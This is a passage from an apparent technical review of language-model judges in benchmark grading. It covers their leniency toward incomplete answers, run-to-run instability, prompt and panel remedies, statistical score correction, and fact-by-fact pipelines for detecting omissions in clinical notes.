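Suppose the rule counts "November 1989" as incorrect, so the correct score is 0, but a judge accepts it in 70% of runs. The systematic error is then 0.7. The standard deviation is about 0.46 for a single verdict, 0.23 for the average of four, and 0.11 for the average of sixteen. Averaging more runs reduces this random variation but leaves the systematic error at 0.7.

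A majority vote makes this case worse, because a vote of three runs will accept the answer 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single run. Voting helps only if the judge is usually right about the answer. If the judge accepted "November 1989" in 30% of runs, a vote of three would accept it 22% of the time.

Different judges can also share a systematic error. In Feng and colleagues' study, annotators found 26 answers factually correct that the dataset's reference-based labels marked as incorrect. Judges that had only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Repeating the grading would only have measured those low scores more precisely.

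### Which verdicts change between runs

Feng and colleagues ran four of their earlier graders twice, three on 427 answers to short factual questions and one on 143. For each possible output, they computed the share of answers receiving it in the first run that received it again in the second. The least repeatable outputs were "cannot judge" and in-between labels such as "coarser" and "partial". Decisions about whether a response was correct, or whether it answered the question at all, were far more stable.

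Most of the answers that received an unstable output were correct. Of those marked "cannot judge", 79% to 89% were correct, depending on the grader, though each grader gave this output to only 9 to 28 answers. A benchmark that leaves out answers its judge can't grade would therefore lose mostly correct ones.

Repeated grading gives the most direct evidence that judges grade incomplete answers inconsistently, but the repeat rate exaggerates the instability of rare labels. Suppose a judge labels 250 answers "equivalent" and 20 "coarser" in the first run. In the second run, 8 answers move from "coarser" to "equivalent" and 8 others move the other way. The repeat rate is then 60% for "coarser" and 97% for "equivalent", although both figures reflect the same inconsistency in telling the two labels apart.

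A change of label also matters less if the two labels earn similar scores. This is true of easily confused labels in Feng and colleagues' own grader.

Overall, the judges' scores changed little between runs. On 998 new answers, a judge that returned only 0 or 1 changed its verdict on 1.8% of answers. It was prompted to give partially correct answers a 0, which may have made it more consistent. A judge with a five-point scale changed its score by an average of 0.02 on a range from 0 to 1.

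Replacing the judge's model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra made only slightly more difference. The two models disagreed on 2.6% of the answers that both graded as 0 or 1. But GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers, depending on the prompt, while DeepSeek declined almost none. The 2.6% excludes those answers, which were probably among the hardest to grade.

### Instability in other kinds of grading

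Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found much larger changes on tasks without short answers. In *Rating Roulette*, they ran three open models as judges, three times each. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, it chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie.

They measured how well each judge agreed with itself using Krippendorff's alpha:

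α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between runs, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be interpreted like Scott's pi, but it works for any number of runs and can give large score differences more weight than small ones.

| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy on summaries: one run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
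| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge used the two summary labels equally often, an alpha of 0.33 would mean that two runs disagreed on about a third of the summaries, and an alpha of 0.79 would mean that they disagreed on about a tenth. On the conversations, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

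The accuracy figures compare the judges with human labels and give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. Majority voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Qwen 3 still had an error rate of 19.4% after voting, so most of its error was probably systematic. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this harms accuracy, but the losses were no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

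The researchers did not report separate results for omissions, so we can conclude little from their results about incomplete answers specifically. The summary prompt lists omitted key points as one of five grounds for calling a summary inconsistent. Nearly every summary leaves something out, so the judge has to decide which points are key, and this may have contributed to the instability.

Newer judges' verdicts also vary between runs, even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare pairs of responses, repeating every comparison ten times. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% between runs. The rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight was unstable. Individual judges' rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects that the variation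 comes from rounding differences in how cloud servers process requests, but did not test this.

Chance affects grades more at higher temperatures. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reported that at temperature 1, two smaller OpenAI models had average flip rates of about 14% over 29 tasks, and one of them reached 56% on a single question.

Borderline cases again seem to account for much of the variation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev estimated the probability that a student's chemistry answer met a given criterion, and repeated this five times. Only about 3% of its verdicts changed, all of them where the mean probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A separate language-model judge, tested twice on 82 such decisions, gave the same verdict both times on 71.

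The choice of judge can affect rankings more than the variation between runs does. The top of Ayyagari's leaderboard stayed the same in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. When two of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models judged instead, 18% to 29% of model pairs changed order from Gemini's ranking. This result was sensitive to answers that a length limit had cut off, so judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers. However, an answer that stops mid-text differs from one that gives only the month.

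### An essay that omits the decisive law

Model judges and human examiners weighed the same omission differently in a study of Thailand's bar examination, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026). Three trained examiners and 26 model judges graded the same 15 essay answers, and all of them had the question, an official answer and the official grading regulation.

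In one question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two former directors bought refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The task was to say whether the seller could demand payment from the company, and on what ground. The official answer is yes, because section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acted in good faith. Three essays reached the right conclusion without naming that section. The table shows their scores out of 10 from the examiners and five of the judges.

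| Grader | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the regulation, an essay with the right conclusion gets 0 or 1 if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is "good". The regulation doesn't specify which label fits an essay that omits the decisive section, so it allows both extremes. Essay 1 discussed good faith, so examiners B and C treated the missing section number as a minor gap, while examiner A treated it as decisive.

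The omission alone may not explain the score of 1. Section 1023/1 is relevant to only the first half of the question. Each half is worth 5 points in the official answer, and Essay 1 reached the right conclusion on both. Under the regulation, graders score each issue separately, so examiner A may also have found fault with the reasoning in the second half.

Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all noticed the omission and named section 1023/1 in their explanations for all three essays. In the experiments with deleted text, judges often missed what had been removed, but here the official answer named the missing section and explained why it mattered.

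Rerunning these three judges would not have revealed the examiners' disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues regraded all 15 answers three times at temperature zero. The standard deviation of an answer's scores averaged 0 points for Claude, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro, while examiners A and C differed by 7 points on Essay 1. Comparing more judges reveals some of the range, since GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, both from OpenAI, differed by 7 points on Essays 2 and 3.

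Most judges were closer to the two lenient examiners. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on the three essays, and only GPT-5.4 Nano averaged below 3. A benchmark maker who chooses the judge that best matches the average human score would therefore tend to get one that is lenient about such an omission.

The three essays also account for most of the examiners' disagreement. Removing them from the 15 answers raises alpha from 0.36 to 0.73 for the examiners, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 for the three main judges. The researchers overstate agreement on the other 12 answers when they call it universal among the 29 graders, because the judges' average scores on those answers ranged from about 4.7 to 7.4. The result for omissions depends on one missing section, three essays and one strict examiner.

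### How grading errors affect the choice of a confidence rule

Grading errors can change decisions even if they barely affect the average score. Feng and colleagues studied the choice between *confidence rules*, which assign each answer a probability of being correct. The simplest rule uses the probability the model states, and others rescale that number to fit a set of labeled answers. A system can then answer when the confidence passes a threshold and abstain otherwise.

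A common way to compare rules is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the confidence and the label (1 or 0). Lower is better. Suppose two rules give an answer confidences p and q, the judge gives it score s, and the human label is Y. Under the judge's score, the first rule's squared gap minus the second's is

(p − s)² − (q − s)² = p² − q² − 2s(p − q)

Under the human label, Y replaces s. Subtracting the human version from the judge's gives the effect of the grading error:

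shift = −2(p − q)(s − Y)

Averaging the shifts over all answers gives the exact change in the comparison. A negative value favors the first rule. Each error s − Y counts in proportion to the gap between the two rules' confidences, so an error has no effect on an answer to which both rules assign the same confidence.

In an example from Feng and colleagues, exact match rejects a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference. A rescaled rule gives the answer a confidence of 0.72, and the model's own confidence is 1.00. Under the human label of 1, the squared errors are 0.28² = 0.078 and 0, so the model's own confidence has the lower error. Under the exact-match label of 0, they are 0.72² = 0.518 and 1, so the rescaled rule has the lower error by 0.482. Switching from the human label to exact match therefore moves the rescaled rule's error minus the model's own from 0.078 to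 −0.482. This shift of −0.56 equals −2 × (−0.28) × (−1), where −0.28 is the difference in confidence and −1 is the change in label.

Accepting an incomplete answer has the opposite effect. Suppose the grading rule counts "November 1989" as incorrect but a judge accepts it, and two confidence rules assign it confidences of 0.60 and 0.90. The shift is −2 × (−0.30) × 1 = +0.60, in favor of the rule with the higher confidence. Leniency toward incomplete answers therefore favors rules that are overconfident about them. If the judge makes this error in every run, averaging its scores will not remove the bias.

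### The pilot and the repeat

To see whether such errors change real choices, Feng and colleagues had two models answer questions from three datasets and state their confidence. They used exact-match labels to fit the rescaled rules and pick one rule for each model-dataset pair. They then tested the chosen rules on 141 new answers with human labels.

The chosen rules looked better than the models' own confidence by 0.239 Brier points when graded by exact match, but were worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when graded by the human labels. Both comparisons used the same answers and confidences, so the labels alone caused the reversal.

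In practice, the chosen rules abstained too often. With a threshold of 0.8, they accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 answers and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones. At this threshold, the researchers penalize an accepted wrong answer four times as much as they reward a correct one, so the net loss was 57.4 − 4 × 7.8 = 26.2 points. With a threshold of 0.9 and a nine-to-one penalty, the chosen rules scored better, although that result depended on 19 answers with a stated confidence of exactly 0.9.

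The effect was weaker when they repeated the procedure on 255 fresh questions and chose one rule for all models and datasets. On 144 test answers, the chosen rule looked 0.121 better under exact match but was 0.017 worse under human labels (95% interval −0.031 to 0.060, which includes zero). The pilot may have exaggerated the problem, partly because it chose each rule using an average of only 16 questions per dataset.

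Neither experiment shows that incomplete answers cause such reversals. In the pilot, exact match erred mostly on paraphrases and on answers whose references were faulty. In an audit of 60 answers, the researchers found three that matched a reference only partly, and in all three the reference was incomplete. For example, one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference included only the end.

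Model judges did better than exact match in the pilot. When all the answers were pooled, every judge led to the same choice of rule as the human labels. But on one model's answers to one dataset, a group of only about 20, a five-point judge led to the wrong choice in every run. The researchers shuffled its errors among answers with the same human label, which kept the number and size of the errors the same. The wrong choice remained in only 8.2% of the shuffles, so it depended mainly on which answers the judge had misgraded.

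On the fresh questions, judges given only the references ranked the rules no better than exact match did. The models' own confidence beat each of three alternatives by 0.020 to 0.026 Brier points when scored with human labels, but lost to all three when scored with these judges' labels.

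## Trials of new prompts, several judges, better references and statistical correction

Developers can make a lenient judge stricter by rewriting its prompt, but the stricter judge may also reject complete answers more often. To tell whether a remedy helps, researchers have to measure its effect on both complete and incomplete answers.

### Moving a threshold and improving separation

Suppose a judge rates 100 incomplete answers and 100 complete ones as low, middle or high:

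| Rating | Incomplete answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 10 |
| Middle | 40 | 30 |
| High | 40 | 60 |

A developer who flags only the low ratings catches 20 incomplete answers and wrongly flags 10 complete ones. Flagging the middle ratings as well catches 60 but wrongly flags 40. This moves the threshold without making the judge better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. A judge that separated them better might rate 60 of the incomplete answers low but still only 10 of the complete ones.

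A common measure of separation is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete answer gets a lower rating than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judge in the table has an AUC of 0.61, which does not depend on which ratings the developer decides to flag.

Rewording a prompt can have the same effect as moving a threshold. Fox and colleagues tried two prompts on 300 medical texts, 156 of which contained an error that physicians had labeled. The prompts were identical except that one also told the judge to check for completeness. With this addition, the judge flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts instead of 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the error-free texts instead of 52.8%. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.800 and 0.811. None of the errors were omissions, so the extra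 instruction seems to have made the judge stricter about everything.

The number of errors a judge reports can depend heavily on its prompt. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors with the old instruction and 79.0% with a new one. These percentages alone don't show which instruction gave more accurate verdicts.

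A stricter threshold can also increase the total number of errors, because complete answers usually far outnumber incomplete ones. In the earlier example of model A, the judge wrongly rejected 21 of 700 correct answers and wrongly accepted 26 of 40 under-specified ones. If a new prompt halved the wrong acceptances but doubled the wrong rejections, the judge would make 13 fewer errors of the first kind and 21 more of the second.

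### Longer prompts for the trivia judges

Thakur and colleagues tested whether more detailed instructions improve agreement with people. Their two shortest prompts, about 45 and 58 tokens long, contain only a request for a verdict based on the references. A 245-token prompt adds the requirement that an answer contain all the information in the reference. The longest, at 301 tokens, includes the "December" example and an explicit statement that under-specified answers are incorrect.

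Only the three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, seemed to benefit from the longer prompts, and only slightly. The others agreed less with people as the prompts got longer. The researchers suggest that weaker models can't follow many instructions at once. The longest prompt is also inconsistent, since it requires a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", but then allows "maybe correct" and "maybe incorrect".

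The slight gain is weak evidence of how the rule affected incomplete answers, because they were too rare to change overall agreement much. If about 7% of incorrect answers were under-specified, as the recount of the error table suggested, the roughly two-thirds of them that GPT-4 Turbo accepted would be only about 1.3% of all answers. Rejecting all of those would have raised its Scott's pi by about 0.03. A small rise in pi could therefore mean that the rule worked almost perfectly on incomplete answers or that it had no effect on them. Reporting error recall for each prompt would have settled the question.

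### Five remedies for clinical notes

Fox and colleagues, who measured incomplete notes separately, tried five kinds of remedy on their pairs of clinical notes, in which one note is missing a fact. The table shows how each remedy changed paired discrimination on omissions, where 0.5 is chance, and how often the judge flagged single notes. Each of the first three rows gives ranges over four comparisons.

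| Change | Gain in paired discrimination | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check completeness as well as support | 0.036 to 0.082 | from 1.0–9.6% to 4.7–42.3% | from 1.5–8.9% to 5.7–32.1% |
| Give a 0–10 score instead of yes or no | 0.043 to 0.073 | from 9.6–42.3% to 1.0–8.3% | from 7.4–32.1% to 1.5–6.5% |
| Combine eight responses | 0.009 to 0.052 | from 1.0–40.3% to 2.4–42.3% | from 1.5–31.8% to 2.1–32.1% |
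| Add an instruction to report omissions | 0.051 | from 13.1% to 25.6% | 12.1% both times |
| Optimize the prompt automatically | 0.004 | from 13.0% to 8.4% | 6.4% both times |

Asking about completeness made the judge flag more notes with omissions and more clean notes, and asking for a score made it flag fewer of both. Combining eight responses had the smallest average effect of these three changes. Fox and colleagues conclude that all five remedies shifted the judge's threshold without making it usable. They call a judge usable if it flags notes with omissions more often than chance would explain, while flagging at most 10% of clean notes.

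The added instruction fits this description less well than the others because it did improve separation, nearly doubling the share of omissions detected without increasing false alarms. The researchers acknowledge this exception. Even with the instruction, the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes, just above their limit. The original prompt said that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line without adding the new instruction did not help.

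Even with the improved prompt, most of the judge's flags would be false alarms if omissions were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the judge would, at these rates, correctly flag about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 109 of the other 900.

For the fifth remedy, the researchers used GEPA, a program that has a language model study a judge's mistakes and rewrite its prompt. GEPA keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a set of examples. The researchers let GEPA learn from 45 consultations, used 20 others to choose between prompts, and tested the winner on 47 unseen ones. In a separate search, for a judge that checks facts one at a time, the winning prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to choose it but lost 2.3 points on the 47 unseen ones.

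These failures apply to judges with limited reasoning. Fox and colleagues turned extended reasoning off and limited each response to 1,024 tokens, so they could not fairly test a prompt that called for a long procedure.

### Completeness judges for medical chatbots

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits with chatbot answers to patients' questions. The three model judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training. Each graded with a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist specific to each question.

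The answers came from two collections. In MedExpert, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers and rated their severity. HealthBench provided 1,281 more answers and the criteria that clinicians had written for them. The researchers counted 34% of the MedExpert answers and 77% of the HealthBench answers as incomplete.

Apart from one circular comparison, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with these judges, clinicians would have to review 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

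The researchers then gave the judges worked examples and told them to look for missing information and reason in four steps. Using the three-point scale on HealthBench, Llama 3.3 now caught 47% of incomplete answers, up from 4%. The precision figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 28% of complete answers, up from about 1%.

DeLucia and colleagues call this a threshold shift and say that AUC stayed flat in all cases, but here it rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Across the twelve combinations of model, scale and collection, AUC rose in seven and fell in five, with an average gain of less than 0.02, so their conclusion holds on average but doesn't fit the example they use for it. A three-point scale produces many ties, which pull AUC toward 0.5. The new prompt may have raised AUC partly by making Llama 3.3 use more of the scale, which would reveal differences it could already detect.

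Mistakes in the labels could make the judges look worse than they are. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 decided which of the clinicians' criteria each answer met, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them. Label mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because the judges did even worse on MedExpert, where clinicians marked the omissions themselves.

The comparison in which judges used the clinicians' HealthBench checklists is circular because the labels came from the same checklists. The AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 therefore mainly shows that models agree on whether an answer contains a listed item. On MedExpert, where a model had to write the checklist first, AUC fell to about 0.50. Deciding what an answer should contain may therefore be harder for a judge than checking for it.

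When model judges and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician's explanation cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. GPT-5 Mini compared the explanations, so these percentages also rest on a model's judgment.

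The new prompt also changed how judges missed omissions. With the three-point scale, the share of misses in which the judge did not identify the clinician's concern at all fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share in which it identified the omission and treated it as minor rose by 27.3 percentage points. A prompt can apparently help a judge identify an omission without helping it assess whether the omission matters.

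### Several judges

Some benchmarks use a panel of judges to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) graded short answers about English and Kiswahili by majority vote among Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini-3.6 Flash. All three judges agreed on 92.1% of the answers about English and 97.0% of those about Kiswahili. The researchers don't report agreement with human graders, so these figures measure the judges' consistency with each other, not their accuracy.

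A majority vote helps only if the judges make mistakes on different answers. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 20 of 100 incomplete answers. If no two judges accept the same answer, the majority rejects all 100. If all three accept the same 20, the majority accepts those 20 too, and the unanimous votes make the wrong verdicts look reliable.

The trivia data show that shared errors can be common. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 66.1% of the under-specified answers and Llama-3 70B accepted 76.7%. These percentages add up to 142.8%, so at least 42.8% of the answers must have been accepted by both judges. A panel of these two and any third judge would therefore accept at least that share by majority vote.

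An incomplete list of accepted answers can also mislead every judge on a panel. Lelièvre and colleagues told their judges to accept differences in capitalization, hyphenation and spacing, but not synonyms. During development, they noticed that many models were giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list. Judges that followed the instructions would all have rejected it. The researchers found the problem by reading the answers and the judges' written justifications, and counting votes would not have been an adequate substitute.

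A panel could instead accept an answer only if every judge accepts it. This would catch more incomplete answers, but it would also reject every complete answer that any judge wrongly rejects. If three judges each wrongly reject a different 3% of complete answers, the panel wrongly rejects 9%.

### Better references

References written by people can improve a judge's verdicts substantially. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,200 model answers to questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. They compared judges that had a reference written by an expert, a reference they had generated themselves, or none. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, using its own answers as references cut its Cohen's kappa from 0.86 to 0.16 when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

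The table gives kappa for several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the first two is small enough to be due to chance, so a reference's correctness may matter more than who wrote it. But unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 references that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

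In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) studied how the presence and position of a reference answer affect judges in three languages. As the title indicates, judges can give too much credit without a reference.

Neither study isolates answers that are merely incomplete. The experts in *No Free Labels* marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, a rule that applies more to false content than to missing content. In the experiments that removed facts from long answers, a complete reference helped judges find false facts much more than it helped them find missing ones.

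A longer list of accepted answers mainly fixes errors in which the judge is too strict. The second reviewer of the Kiswahili questions edited 10 of them, mostly to add valid answers missing from the list. But the makers still have to decide whether to list a less specific answer such as "November 1989", and if they leave it out, a lenient judge may accept it anyway.

Benchmark makers can instead write references at several levels of precision and assign credit to each. For the Berlin question, "9 November 1989" might earn 1 point, "November 1989" half a point and "1989" a quarter. The judge then picks the most precise reference that the answer matches. This should be easier than noticing a missing day, because "November 1989" now matches one of the references exactly.

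The makers still have to choose how much credit to give under-specified answers, and their choice can change a ranking. In the earlier example, models A and B both had 700 correct answers out of 1,000, but A had 40 under-specified answers and B had 100. With no credit for those answers, a perfect judge would give both models 70 points out of 100. With half credit, A would get 72 and B would get 75. If the makers published the share of answers at each level, readers could apply their own weights.

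Levels work better for coarser answers than for partial ones. A date has an obvious order of precision, but a question asking for the three Brontë sisters has six possible partial answers, and one asking for the five Tudor monarchs has 30. For such questions, it is simpler to list the required items separately and count how many the answer contains.

### Correcting the score afterwards

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and correct the benchmark score for its known errors. The standard correction uses two rates from a set of human-labeled answers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If a model's true score is t, the judge's observed score should be

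observed score = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives

t = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A, the judge accepted 679 of 700 correct answers and rejected 269 of 300 incorrect ones. Sensitivity is therefore 0.970 and specificity 0.897. The judge gave model A a score of 71.0, and the formula returns the true score:

(0.710 + 0.897 − 1) / (0.970 + 0.897 − 1) = 0.700

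Applying the same rates to model B lowers its observed score only from 74.9 to 74.5, although its true score is also 70.0. The correction removes so little of the error because under-specified answers make up 33% of model B's incorrect answers, compared with 13% of model A's. The judge's specificity is therefore lower for model B (0.767) than for model A (0.897). With model B's specificity, the formula gives the true score of 70.0.

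The developer therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for wrong and under-specified answers, and to know how common each type is among a new model's incorrect answers. A single observed score can't show this, because a few more under-specified answers can raise it as much as a few more correct ones. People would have to label some of the new model's answers, or the judge would have to report under-specified answers as a separate class with known error rates.

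Correcting a score with rates from another kind of task can make it less accurate. On the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law*, the judge gave GPT-4o's answers 62.1, while people gave them 72.0. Applying Model A's rates would lower the judge's score to 59.7, further from the human score, because those rates are for a mostly lenient judge and the legal judge was mostly strict.

The correction also magnifies random error when the judge is poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Its denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals the P_c that Thakur and colleagues estimated for each trivia judge. For GPT-4 Turbo this is 0.87, so an error of one point in the observed score becomes about 1.15 points. For Gemma 2B it is 0.38, and the same error becomes 2.6 points.

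Statistical correction is unreliable when a judge performs near chance. One of the clinical judges flagged 40.3% of notes with an omission and 31.8% of notes without one. If a hospital used this judge to estimate how many of its notes had omissions, the correction would divide by the difference between those rates, 0.085. An error of one percentage point in the share of notes flagged would then become an error of about 12 points in the estimate.

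Statistical correction has nevertheless done better than voting in at least one setting. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged that feedback. Most of the models accepted nearly all of it, right or wrong. A regression model fitted to human labels corrected the resulting scores more accurately than any method of combining the judges' votes. The test does not cover incomplete answers to factual questions.

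Labeling a random sample of each model's own answers avoids the assumption that all models make the same kinds of mistakes. The developer computes the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on the sample, then subtracts it from the judge's score for the full set of answers. For model B, the difference should be about 4.9 points. With 200 labeled answers, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points, compared with about 6 if the developer used only the human labels.

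The labels have to follow the benchmark's rule for incomplete answers, or the correction will move the score toward the wrong target. They also apply only to the judge the developer tested. As *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out, an update to the underlying model creates a new version of the judge even if the product's name stays the same, so the developer would need to measure its errors again.

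## Trials of graders that check one fact at a time

A judge that grades the answer "Charlotte and Emily" normally has to work out for itself whether anything is missing. A fact-by-fact grader gives the judge a list of facts the answer must contain, and the judge marks each one as present or absent. The missing sister has her own entry on the list, so the judge checks for her specifically. TREC, a series of search evaluations, uses a similar method called nugget scoring, in which a nugget is one fact that a good answer should contain.

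For the question about which three Brontë sisters wrote novels, the list has three items. A program can then combine the verdicts by requiring every item or by giving credit for the share found:

| Answer | Charlotte? | Emily? | Anne? | Every item required | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charlotte, Emily and Anne" | yes | yes | yes | correct | 1 |
| "Charlotte and Emily" | yes | yes | no | incorrect | 0.67 |
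| "Emily" | no | yes | no | incorrect | 0.33 |
| "Charlotte, Emily and Maria" | yes | yes | no | incorrect | 0.67 |

The list shows the omission but not how much credit the answer deserves, so the benchmark's makers still have to choose a scoring rule. The second and fourth answers also get the same result, because the list covers only what an answer should include. Catching "Maria" as a false claim requires a separate check.

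Weighting every item equally works badly for the Berlin question. If the list splits the date into day, month and year, "November 1989" gets two items out of three, and so does "10 November 1989". The question was about the day, so a share-based rule would have to give the day most of the weight.

### A pipeline for clinical notes

Fox and colleagues, whose ordinary judges rarely detected a missing fact in a clinical note, also built a fact-by-fact grader. It is a pipeline, meaning a fixed series of model calls:

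1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 on average.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. About 38 remain.
3. The judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. The pipeline takes a second look at any fact marked absent.
5. A program flags the note if a fact graded critical is absent.

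The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes that had an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It did better on omissions that the benchmark rates as critical, flagging 39.7% of them.

In the earlier example of 1,000 notes, 100 of which have an omission, the best rewording of an ordinary prompt produced about 26 correct flags and 109 false ones. At its measured rates, the pipeline would produce about 25 correct flags and 24 false ones. The pipeline would find no more omissions, but a clinician would waste much less time on false flags.

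Much of the benefit comes from the last step, which applies the rule about critical facts to the verdicts. On a subset of 151 pairs, this rule caught 20.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts to flag notes with a low share of the listed facts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact among 38 barely changes that share, and even clean notes don't cover everything on the list. Coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

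The researchers devised this rule after seeing the verdicts on those 151 pairs, which could make it look better than it is. However, it caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions that they had not used to design it. Extending the rule to facts of moderate importance raised detection to 59.0%, but the extended rule also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, since good notes often leave such facts out.

### A physician's view of ten disputed notes

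Fox and colleagues also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge had given opposite verdicts. The physician did not know which grader had given which verdict or whether anyone had edited the notes, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

In six of the ten, the pipeline had identified the fact that the researchers removed, such as an allergy to clindamycin. Another of the ten was a "clean" note that the pipeline had flagged. The benchmark counts that as a false alarm, although the physician agreed with the flag. The "clean" notes are complete only relative to the researchers' own list of facts, so some false alarms may point to real gaps.

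This evidence is limited because the physician is an author of the paper, and because a sample of disagreements can't reveal omissions that both graders missed. The physician was also less convinced by the pipeline's importance grades. Of ten facts that had triggered a flag, the physician rated only one as critical when grading blind and six after reviewing the context, though all ten seemed clinically relevant.

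### The same procedure in one call

The second detector was a prompt from an early search by GEPA, the program that rewrites prompts based on a judge's mistakes. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. With the study's usual limits on reasoning and length, the prompt barely distinguished notes with an omission from clean ones, flagging 23.0% of the former and 21.9% of the latter.

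Fox and colleagues then ran the same prompt with extended reasoning and a limit of 12,000 tokens. The judge now gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. A majority vote over three runs caught 36.9% of omissions and 58.9% of the critical ones, and falsely flagged 6.2% of clean notes. In the example of 1,000 notes, this method would produce about 37 correct flags and 56 false ones.

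| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | the missing fact and its importance | a score below 10 |

The difference in cost is smaller than it looks. The pipeline's price falls to $0.14 per note when several notes from one consultation share the same fact list. The single call's price appears to cover one run, but its detection rate in the table comes from three runs, which would also cost about $0.14. A single run caught 38.6% to 41.0% of omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% to 9.8% of clean notes.

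The pipeline's flag names one fact for the clinician to look for. With only a score of 9, the clinician has to reread the whole note against the transcript.

### How much the list contributes

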